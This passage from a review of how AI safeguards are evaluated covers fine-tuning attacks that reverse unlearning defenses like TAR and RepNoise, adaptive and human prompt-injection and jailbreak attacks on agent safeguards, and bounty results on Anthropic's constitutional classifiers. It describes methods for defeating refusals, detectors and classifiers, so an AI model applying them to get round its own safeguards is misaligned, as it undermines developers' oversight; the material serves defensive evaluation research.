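3. Compute the change that would make them more uncertain, and apply it to the model from before the attack.
4. Add a correction that keeps the model's other abilities.

In symbols, the training solves

$$\min_\theta\;\; \lambda_{\mathrm{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

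where L_TR is low when the attacked model is uncertain, L_retain is low when the model keeps its abilities, and the two λ's are weights. Differentiating through 64 steps of fine-tuning would be very expensive. TAR treats the attack as adding a fixed shift to the weights, so the gradient at the attacked weights can stand in for the gradient at the original ones.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters against 26 fine-tuning attacks on biology, most of them 500 steps long.

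| Safeguard | General knowledge | WMDP biology before attack | WMDP biology after attack (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

The results for chemistry and cybersecurity were similar, averaging 27.1% and 28.6% after the attacks. TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded on 63.9% of HarmBench requests with TAR, 72.5% with ordinary refusal training, and 84.8% with circuit breakers. Fine-tuning therefore removed whatever protection circuit breakers give against prompts.

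TAR made the model more resistant to tampering but lowered its general-knowledge score by about 13 points in the biology version. Tamirisa and colleagues also reported that TAR's robustness varied when attackers used some learning rates or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest fixed.

### How small changes reversed the result

Qi and colleagues re-examined TAR and an earlier safeguard, RepNoise, which pushes the representations of harmful text toward random noise. They used the developers' released models and code, and tested only fine-tuning attacks of the kind the developers had claimed their safeguards could withstand.

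Rerunning the attacks with different random seeds was enough to break both RepNoise and TAR. The original RepNoise tests used a fixed order of training examples, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the worst of the five runs left the model about as harmful as one with no safeguard. They also repeated three of the original attacks on TAR in the same way. TAR's developers had reported that two of these failed completely and that the third restored accuracy to about 45%. In the new runs, each attack raised accuracy above 60% at least once. The original numbers were within the range of the new results, so the developers had reported real outcomes of attacks that sometimes fail.

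Replacing the developers' training code with a widely used public library made the attacks more reliable. A flaw in the RepNoise code may partly explain this. The code trained the model to predict the prompt and the padding (filler tokens that make examples equally long) as well as the harmful answer, so part of the attack's training went into irrelevant text. About three quarters of the test examples also appeared in the data used to train and attack the model, which makes the original scores harder to interpret.

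The most informative change was to the learning rate. In some of the original attacks on TAR, the loss jumped during the first few steps because the gradients were extremely large. Qi and colleagues suspected that these early steps damaged the model and that the safeguard depended on this damage. So they raised the learning rate gradually over 100 steps instead of 30 and lowered it afterward. The jump mostly disappeared, the loss fell smoothly toward zero, and the attack recovered most of the biology knowledge every time.

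Tamirisa and colleagues had seen a similar problem while designing TAR. With an earlier training objective, the model learned to make the attacker's loss rise sharply for the first few steps, but then the attack succeeded. They changed the objective so that the simulated attacks failed throughout, but those attacks lasted only 64 steps.

The training had not removed the knowledge, either. Fine-tuning the TAR model on its retain set, which contained none of the unlearned material, largely restored accuracy on WMDP biology. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples restored much of the harmful behavior.

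Averaging had also hidden the worst results. An early version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 fine-tuning steps and reported an average over 28 attacks. Twenty of these were variations on one attack with the same data. Only two used LoRA, a common form of parameter-efficient fine-tuning, and those two largely broke the safeguard. If 26 attacks leave accuracy at 30% and two raise it to 65%, the average is 32.5%, but an attacker who uses either of those two gets 65%. A revised version claims resistance to hundreds of steps.

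Qi and colleagues do not conclude that the safeguards are useless. Both may hinder some attackers, and TAR did make some attack settings unreliable. But an attacker can rerun a failed attack, so a safeguard that works in three runs out of five gives little protection.

### Filtered training data and the tests of 2026

A developer can filter hazardous material out of the pretraining data, as in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), so that it doesn't have to be removed from the model later. An attacker then has to teach the model that material from scratch, which should take longer than recovering suppressed knowledge. The tests used up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, 20 times TAR's usual 500. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that those steps would probably cost about $200.

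That is a lot of fine-tuning by the standards of this research, but not much for a determined attacker. The figure is for a fairly small model, and each step takes more compute on a larger one. According to the post, nobody has rigorously studied how the number of steps changes with model size. If larger models learn new material in fewer steps, the protection could weaken as models improve.

Developers often report that their safeguards resist thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers put the state of the art at several hundred, according to an assessment cited in *TamperBench* (2026). *TamperBench* applies a common set of nine tampering attacks to 21 open-weight models, so that developers no longer choose their own attacks. *TamperTest* measures behavior throughout a fine-tuning run instead of only before and after, and combines the measurements into one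 score, the tamper resistance integral. The full set of measurements is still worth publishing, because a safeguard that fails suddenly and one that weakens steadily can have the same score.

Some attackers may not need to fine-tune. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* tests prefilling and abliteration, which removes the direction in a model's activations associated with refusal. Against safeguards designed to survive fine-tuning, these attacks raised success rates from under 10% to between 16% and 97%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete measure, because people who run a model themselves can change its prompts or internal representations with far fewer resources.

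Papers on new unlearning methods often claim robustness after testing only very light attacks. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) reports that its unlearning score fell only from 7.01 to 6.56 after one pass over 15 examples, and to 6.62 after three passes over five. In both cases the model saw 15 examples, counting repeats. Deeb and Roger's attack showed the model up to 3,768, about 250 times as many. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) tests relearning with a single pass over the forgotten data. Short attacks like these broke RMU, so they are worth running first, but surviving them is weak evidence that the knowledge was removed.

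Other recent work uses harder tests. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) repeats Łucki and colleagues' attacks: fine-tuning on 10 examples of the unlearned material or 1,000 of other material, direction removal, and adapted GCG. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses Deeb and Roger's split into T and V. It attributes the weakness of existing methods to changes along the dominant directions of the model's representations, which relearning easily reverses. Its own method also makes changes along minor directions, and these largely survived the attack. Qi and colleagues' experience with TAR is a reason to wait for outsiders to vary the seeds and learning rates before relying on this result.

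### Checking a fine-tuning attack

A fine-tuning attack, like a prompt search, can stop too early or settle at a bad solution. The learning rate is the setting most likely to cause this. If it is too low, the model barely changes, and if it is too high, the model answers everything badly. In both cases, accuracy on the hazardous questions stays low, so the safeguard appears to work.

The right range of learning rates depends on the optimizer and on which weights the attack trains. Deeb and Roger used rates from 0.0000001 to 0.0000032, while Łucki and colleagues used 0.0002 with LoRA. An evaluator should therefore sweep the learning rate separately for each kind of attack, and widen the sweep if the best result is at either end. When Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise with a more extensive sweep than usual, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

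The attack's training loss shows whether the attack trained properly. If the loss jumps at the start, as it did with TAR, or levels off well above the loss the same attack reaches on an unprotected model, the evaluator should fix the training before judging the safeguard. It also helps to test the model's general knowledge after the attack. If that has collapsed, a low score on hazardous questions shows only that the attack broke the model.

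Accuracy can peak partway through a run, so it is worth testing the model at several points, not just at the end. Choosing the best of many settings also inflates the result a little. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing the settings on half of the test questions and reporting accuracy on the other half.

A single run can easily miss a successful attack, so the evaluator should repeat the attack with different seeds. If 40% of runs succeed, one run fails 60% of the time, but five runs all fail only 8% of the time. If 10% succeed, five runs all fail 59% of the time, and the evaluator needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a success. The evaluator should report the most successful run as well as the average, since attackers can keep whichever model works.

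The number of steps and examples needs a sweep of its own. More data also means more new learning, so the evaluator should run the same sweep on a control, a model that never had the knowledge. Let A_u(n), A_o(n) and A_c(n) be the accuracies of the unlearned model, the original model and the control after training on the same n examples. The share of the original advantage that survived unlearning is

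$$S(n) = \frac{A_u(n) - A_c(n)}{A_o(n) - A_c(n)}$$

If unlearning removed the knowledge, S(n) should stay near 0, because the unlearned model would learn no faster than the control. If unlearning only hid the knowledge, S(n) should rise quickly toward 1. The following numbers are invented.

| Training examples | Original | Unlearned | Never had the knowledge | S(n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 27% | 26% | 3% |
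| 10 | 64% | 55% | 27% | 76% |
| 100 | 65% | 62% | 31% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 67% | 52% | 94% |

Before fine-tuning, the unlearned model performs like the control. After ten examples, it has regained most of its advantage over the control, which has hardly improved. By 1,000 examples, the control has learned much of the material, so the gap between the original model and the control narrows and the test becomes less informative.

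Few evaluators have such a control, because training one means repeating pretraining without the hazardous data. A model trained on filtered data can serve as the control if its developer also releases an unfiltered version. Otherwise, the evaluator can use independent facts or unrelated training text. Evaluators can easily check independence when the facts date from after the model's training data ended. If training on some of these facts improves accuracy on the others, the questions leak information.

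A safeguard can also produce a flat curve by making the model hard to train on anything. To detect this, the evaluator can fine-tune the protected and original models on harmless new facts with the same settings. If the protected model learns these slowly too, its resistance probably comes from unstable or slow training rather than from missing knowledge, and a better optimizer or learning rate may overcome it.

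## Adaptive attacks and human testers as a check on automated results

An automated attack can converge, pass its positive controls and still miss a weakness, because each search covers only certain kinds of input. For example, if a safeguard blocks everything that looks like a GCG suffix, running GCG for more steps will find nothing, even if an ordinary-looking request would get through. In an adaptive attack, the attacker changes the search based on how the safeguard works.

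MELON is a safeguard that protects AI agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. It runs the agent twice, once with the user's real request and once with a dummy request to summarize the retrieved text. If the agent takes the same action both times, the action probably came from hidden instructions, and MELON flags it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, ran an automated search for attacks against MELON on a Llama 3.3 model. The search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the safeguard and 95% of the time with information about its design. With that information, the search soon found instructions that took effect in only one of the two runs.

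An evaluator can also bring in a different kind of attacker. Suppose one attack misses 40% of the weaknesses in a system and another misses 30%. If they miss for unrelated reasons, together they will miss only 12%. Two versions of GCG often fail for the same reason, so the second adds little. A person who writes prompts by hand has different blind spots, so they are a more independent check.

### Twelve safeguards under adaptive attack

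Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, attacked 12 safeguards. Ten protect against prompt injection, and the other two, circuit breakers and a defensive prompt called RPO, protect against jailbreaks.

The researchers had four kinds of attack and used the ones they expected to work best on each safeguard. They used a gradient attack, GCG, only against RPO, because they consider gradient methods still unreliable for text. In their reinforcement-learning attack, a language model without safety training proposes an input, receives the target's response and a score, and revises the input over five rounds. It runs 32 separate sessions per task, and training then reinforces whatever scored well. Their search attack keeps a pool of promising inputs and has Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite them using feedback from a critic model, for up to 800 queries.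 The human attacks came from an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 safeguards. Most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

On HarmBench, the gradient attack succeeded on 96% of requests against RPO, and the reinforcement-learning attack succeeded on 98%. The reinforcement-learning attack also reached 100% against circuit breakers. The improved embedding attack had already matched that result, but it needed access that no chatbot user has, while the reinforcement-learning attack produced ordinary text.

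Reinforcement learning also succeeded in every case against StruQ, which trains a model to keep instructions separate from data. Data Sentinel tests whether untrusted text can distract a second model from repeating a secret key. Against this safeguard, the attack made the target perform the attacker's task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no safeguard.

The fixed attacks supplied with AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for AI agents, had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign, a Llama model trained to resist prompt injection. The adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time.

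The table shows results for the other seven safeguards on 80 AgentDojo tasks, with two of the models tested. The fixed attack is a standard template from the benchmark.

| Safeguard | How it works | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% | 69% |
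| Protect AI | Detector | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | Detector | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | Google's detector | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| MELON | Compares two runs | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The fixed attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, even without a safeguard. A developer who used it to test any of these safeguards on that model would have measured a 0% attack success rate and learned nothing about the safeguard.

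Some of the safeguards seem to help GPT-5 Mini. Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate from 75% to 47%, a larger drop than chance would normally produce over 80 tasks. Nasr and colleagues expect that several parallel searches would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not test this. PIGuard resisted best on Gemini, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

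### People and search on the same tasks

In 29 cases, people and the automated search attacked the same combination of task, model and safeguard. The search succeeded in 69% of these cases, while at least one person succeeded in every case.

Nasr and colleagues' results are direct evidence that a search can converge well short of the worst case. They report that their search usually leveled off after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries. An evaluator looking at that flat curve could easily have concluded that about 30% of the cases were secure, but human testers had broken all of them.

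However, the 100% is a pooled result, and pooling can greatly raise the success rate. If 300 people each have a 1% chance of breaking a system, there is a 95% chance that at least one will succeed. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this and also compare individuals. Three people attempted all 29 cases. The best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The search also had only one run per case, and restarts would probably have helped because its results varied so much between runs.

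The definition of success also matters. The 100% counts any case in which the agent carried out the attacker's task, but the competition also required the agent to finish the user's task. Under that stricter rule, the share of successful submissions against GPT-5 rounded to 0.0% in one challenge, with or without a safeguard.

Averaging over all submissions would not measure human attackers more fairly. In one challenge with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without the PromptGuard detector and 23.8% succeeded with it. A detector is unlikely to make attacks easier, so the difference probably reflects who took part and what they had already learned.

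An earlier comparison on HarmBench also combined automated attacks into an ensemble. According to a review reproduced in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), people succeeded on 51.7% of requests against circuit breakers, while the ensemble succeeded on 8.3%. Against latent adversarial training, which trains a model to withstand disturbances to its internal representations, people succeeded on 75.4% and the ensemble on 10.0%. The gap was smaller for DERTA, which trains a model to refuse even after it has started to comply, with people succeeding on 87.9% and the ensemble on 68.3%. People could build up to a request over several messages, which most standard automated attacks don't do, so some of the gap may come from the format rather than human skill.

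### Objections to the adaptive results

One objection is that almost any safeguard will fail if the attacker has enough compute. Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether each safeguard could be broken, not how hard it was. They accept that a safeguard can be secure because breaking it takes too much computation, as in cryptography, but they don't think a safeguard is secure in this sense if a cluster of GPUs can break it in a day. The search attack also needed fairly few queries to the target model. When it succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and safeguard. The reinforcement-learning attack needed far more, so its 100% success rate against circuit breakers gives little idea of how much they slow down an attacker with fewer resources.

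The attackers also had information that a real attacker might lack. For example, the search against detectors had access to their confidence scores. Nasr and colleagues defend this by citing the standard computer security principle that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows its design. The human results are less open to this objection because the participants had limited feedback and did not know which safeguards were in place.

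Each safeguard also faced a different combination of benchmark and attack. Nasr and colleagues agree that the attack success rates therefore can't be used to rank the safeguards. This limitation matters less for their main claim, because a single working attack is enough to refute a near-zero success rate.

More seriously, an attack may exploit the scoring. The score that guided reinforcement learning against circuit breakers depended partly on the HarmBench classifier, which had a high false-positive rate on that model in the Best-of-N experiments. Against StruQ, the attacker learned to raise its score by repeating the target phrase many times, which gave no information about the safeguard. Nasr and colleagues say they checked all their attacks by hand for this kind of exploitation. In the competition, a program checked the agent's actions, but it also made mistakes, and human judges decided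 appeals.

### Automated attackers in 2026

Automated attackers have since improved. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained against many defending models while those models learned to resist it. The training used roughly as much compute as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models.

Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red on prompt-injection scenarios from a 2025 public competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-5.5, with no special training and no chance to try out its attacks, did about as well as the human participants. GPT-Red, which could query the target and revise its attacks, did much better than both. This doesn't contradict the 29-case comparison, because Wallace and colleagues compared average success rates, not the pooled success of a crowd. They add that people may still think of kinds of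 attack that GPT-Red would miss.

In another test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 used the same tools to try to steal data from a coding agent in ten scenarios. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red went on to break harder ones. An evaluator who had only GPT-5.5 would have seen a plateau caused by the attacker's limits.

GPT-Red's success rate on the competition scenarios was below 4% against GPT-5.6, a newer model. But OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, so GPT-Red is not an independent check on that model. OpenAI left some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks and some whole types of task out of the training. On these, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. It resisted all the human-written attacks from the competition, apart from one scoring error, but people had written those for earlier models. New attacks written by people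 against GPT-5.6 itself would be a better test.

### Effort until the first break

For deployed systems, developers often report how much work it takes to find a serious weakness, usually a universal jailbreak.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the largest such tests. Anthropic had trained one classifier to screen requests and another to screen answers, using synthetic examples generated from written rules. It invited 405 people to attack a Claude model protected by these classifiers, and about 183 actively took part. They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

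Nobody found a universal jailbreak. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gives. Nine reports contained answers to more than six questions at that level. At an unprotected model's full level of detail, the most successful participant got answers to six questions across all their reports.

The classifiers in this test were too strict for a real product, because they would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude's website. A system that refused everything would pass a test of any length. Many of the best reports also exploited the grading. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others got very long answers that matched the grading criteria because they contained so much text. An attacker who wanted usable instructions would have gained less from these methods than the scores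 suggest.

The programmer Simon Willison objected that a jailbreak would still reveal worrying gaps if it worked on only some of the questions. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because a non-expert would need reliable help with many steps. If a process has ten steps and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each, the chance of getting all ten is about 0.6%, assuming the steps are independent. That argument is weaker for an attacker who has some expertise and needs help with only one or two steps.

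Anthropic then opened a public demo with eight questions. The Decoder reported that one participant passed all eight levels within six days, by which time all participants together had spent about 3,700 hours and sent about 300,000 messages. This person did not use a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic later reported that another participant had found one.

### The successor classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions of the system. The first has separate classifiers for requests and answers, like the one tested in 2025. Because attackers had learned to make the model disguise its answers so that they looked harmless on their own, the second uses an "exchange classifier," which evaluates each answer together with the request. The third adds a first stage that needs little compute and passes only suspicious conversations to the main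 classifier. The fourth, the production version, uses a linear probe as its first stage.

Testers again tried to get answers to eight questions. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of them, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. In the last column, a universal jailbreak is an attack that gets answers to all eight.

| Version | Test queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Universal jailbreaks found by paid testers |
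|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0 |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0 |

The production version refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, so excessive refusals can't explain its result. But a single vulnerability is too few to measure a rate precisely. If the production version were no better than the first version, testers would find about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries on average, but they would find one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed the test conditions for the last two versions by raising the maximum reward to $35,000, replacing four of the questions, and giving testers sample questions with grading criteria.

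The two-stage version most clearly shows how much the results depend on the testers. Paid participants in the bounty program found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 queries. Expert testers outside the program found some, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Anyone who relied on the bounty program alone would have wrongly concluded that no universal jailbreak existed.

### Expert time at the UK AI Security Institute

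Specialists can be much faster than a crowd. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and these extract information almost as accurate as a similar model gives without safeguards. The 40-fold difference in effort between two models comes from two tests on biological misuse. The first took an expert about 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness, while the second took more than 7 hours and required a new jailbreak.

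These times come from two successful attacks and are not averages over many attempts. The 10 minutes also exclude the work of discovering the weakness. Still, the change from copying a known attack to inventing a new one matters because it rules out attackers who can only copy.

UK AISI also found that progress was uneven. Basic jailbreaks still worked on other recent systems, and even on the same model, it was often much easier to get answers to requests outside biological misuse. More capable models were not noticeably harder to break. In data from a public competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. UK AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much work developers put into their safeguards.

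The institute's testers sometimes have access that ordinary attackers don't. OpenAI gave them prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, and the reasoning of its internal safety monitors. It also switched off individual safeguards so the testers could test others separately. An attacker without this access would probably need longer, so an attack that takes 7 hours with it could indicate a stronger safeguard than one that takes 7 hours without it.

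### Developers' reports in 2026

Anthropic tested the cybersecurity safeguards of Claude Fable 5 with both people and automated attackers. More than 1,000 hours of red-teaming produced a handful of successful jailbreaks, as SC Media reported in June 2026. An automated attacker succeeded on 5.4% of tasks against Fable 5, compared with 56.6% against the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. The attacker had up to 400 turns and could go back and try again whenever the safeguards blocked it, so the test was fairly demanding. But most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic said it had not yet seen successful jailbreaks on more realistic ones.

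When Fable 5's classifiers detect a cybersecurity request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, according to Anthropic's system card. This complicates scoring, because an attacker may get help from the weaker model without having broken the stronger model's safeguards.

In a September 2026 system card, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. It also reported that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. So a developer's classifiers can work well while the model's own refusals get slightly worse, and a test of the whole system may not reveal the decline.

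OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, also released in September, by rerunning jailbreaks from earlier tests, running new searches with its latest automated attackers, and having people inside and outside the company look for weaknesses. Rerunning old jailbreaks shows whether earlier fixes still work, but it is weak evidence about new attacks, for the same reason that AgentDojo's fixed attacks were. The new searches and the outside testers provide better evidence about new attacks.

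### What a long unbroken test supports

If testers spend T hours on a system without breaking it, and breaks occur at a constant average rate, then the 95% upper bound on that rate is about 3/T per hour, by the same reasoning as for repeated sampling. The corresponding lower bound on the average time to a break is about T/3 hours. This is about 1,600 hours for the 4,720 hours in Anthropic's first test, or about 1,100 using the lower end of the estimate, 3,242 hours.

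The bound applies only to similar people working under similar conditions. It also treats all hours as interchangeable, although 100 hours by one person can achieve more than one hour each by 100 people. Active participants in the 2025 test spent about 26 hours each on average, while the only universal jailbreak that paid testers found for the exchange classifier took 100 hours to develop. Many participants who each stop after a few days could easily miss an attack like that, however many hours they spend in total.

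"Time to break" can also mean either the hours a successful attacker spent or the total hours spent by all testers, including those who failed. The one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's production system took its finder 30 hours, but all the testers together spent an estimated 1,736 hours. UK AISI's 7 hours is a successful attacker's time, so it would be wrong to compare it with the bounty program's 4,720 hours and conclude that one system was hundreds of times stronger.

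Incentives affect when human testers stop improving an attack. In the 2025 program, participants earned the reward once an answer had half the detail of an unprotected model's answer, so they had little reason to improve it further. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that larger incentives might have led to stronger attacks. A $15,000 bounty may also be too little to attract the best attackers, or to persuade them to reveal a method they could use again.

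Feedback can make a test harder or easier for testers than a real attack would be. For most of the 2025 program, participants could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed. Sharma and colleagues consider this generous, because a non-expert attacker could not easily tell whether an answer was correct. But a real attacker can keep trying for months and share methods with others. When Anthropic later gave testers sample questions and grading criteria, the quality of their submissions improved, so some earlier attempts may have failed because testers did not know what counted as success.

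Positive controls can partly account for the testers' skill here too, if evaluators also give them a system with a known weakness without telling them which system it is. An older version of the safeguard would work well, provided its known jailbreaks are not public.
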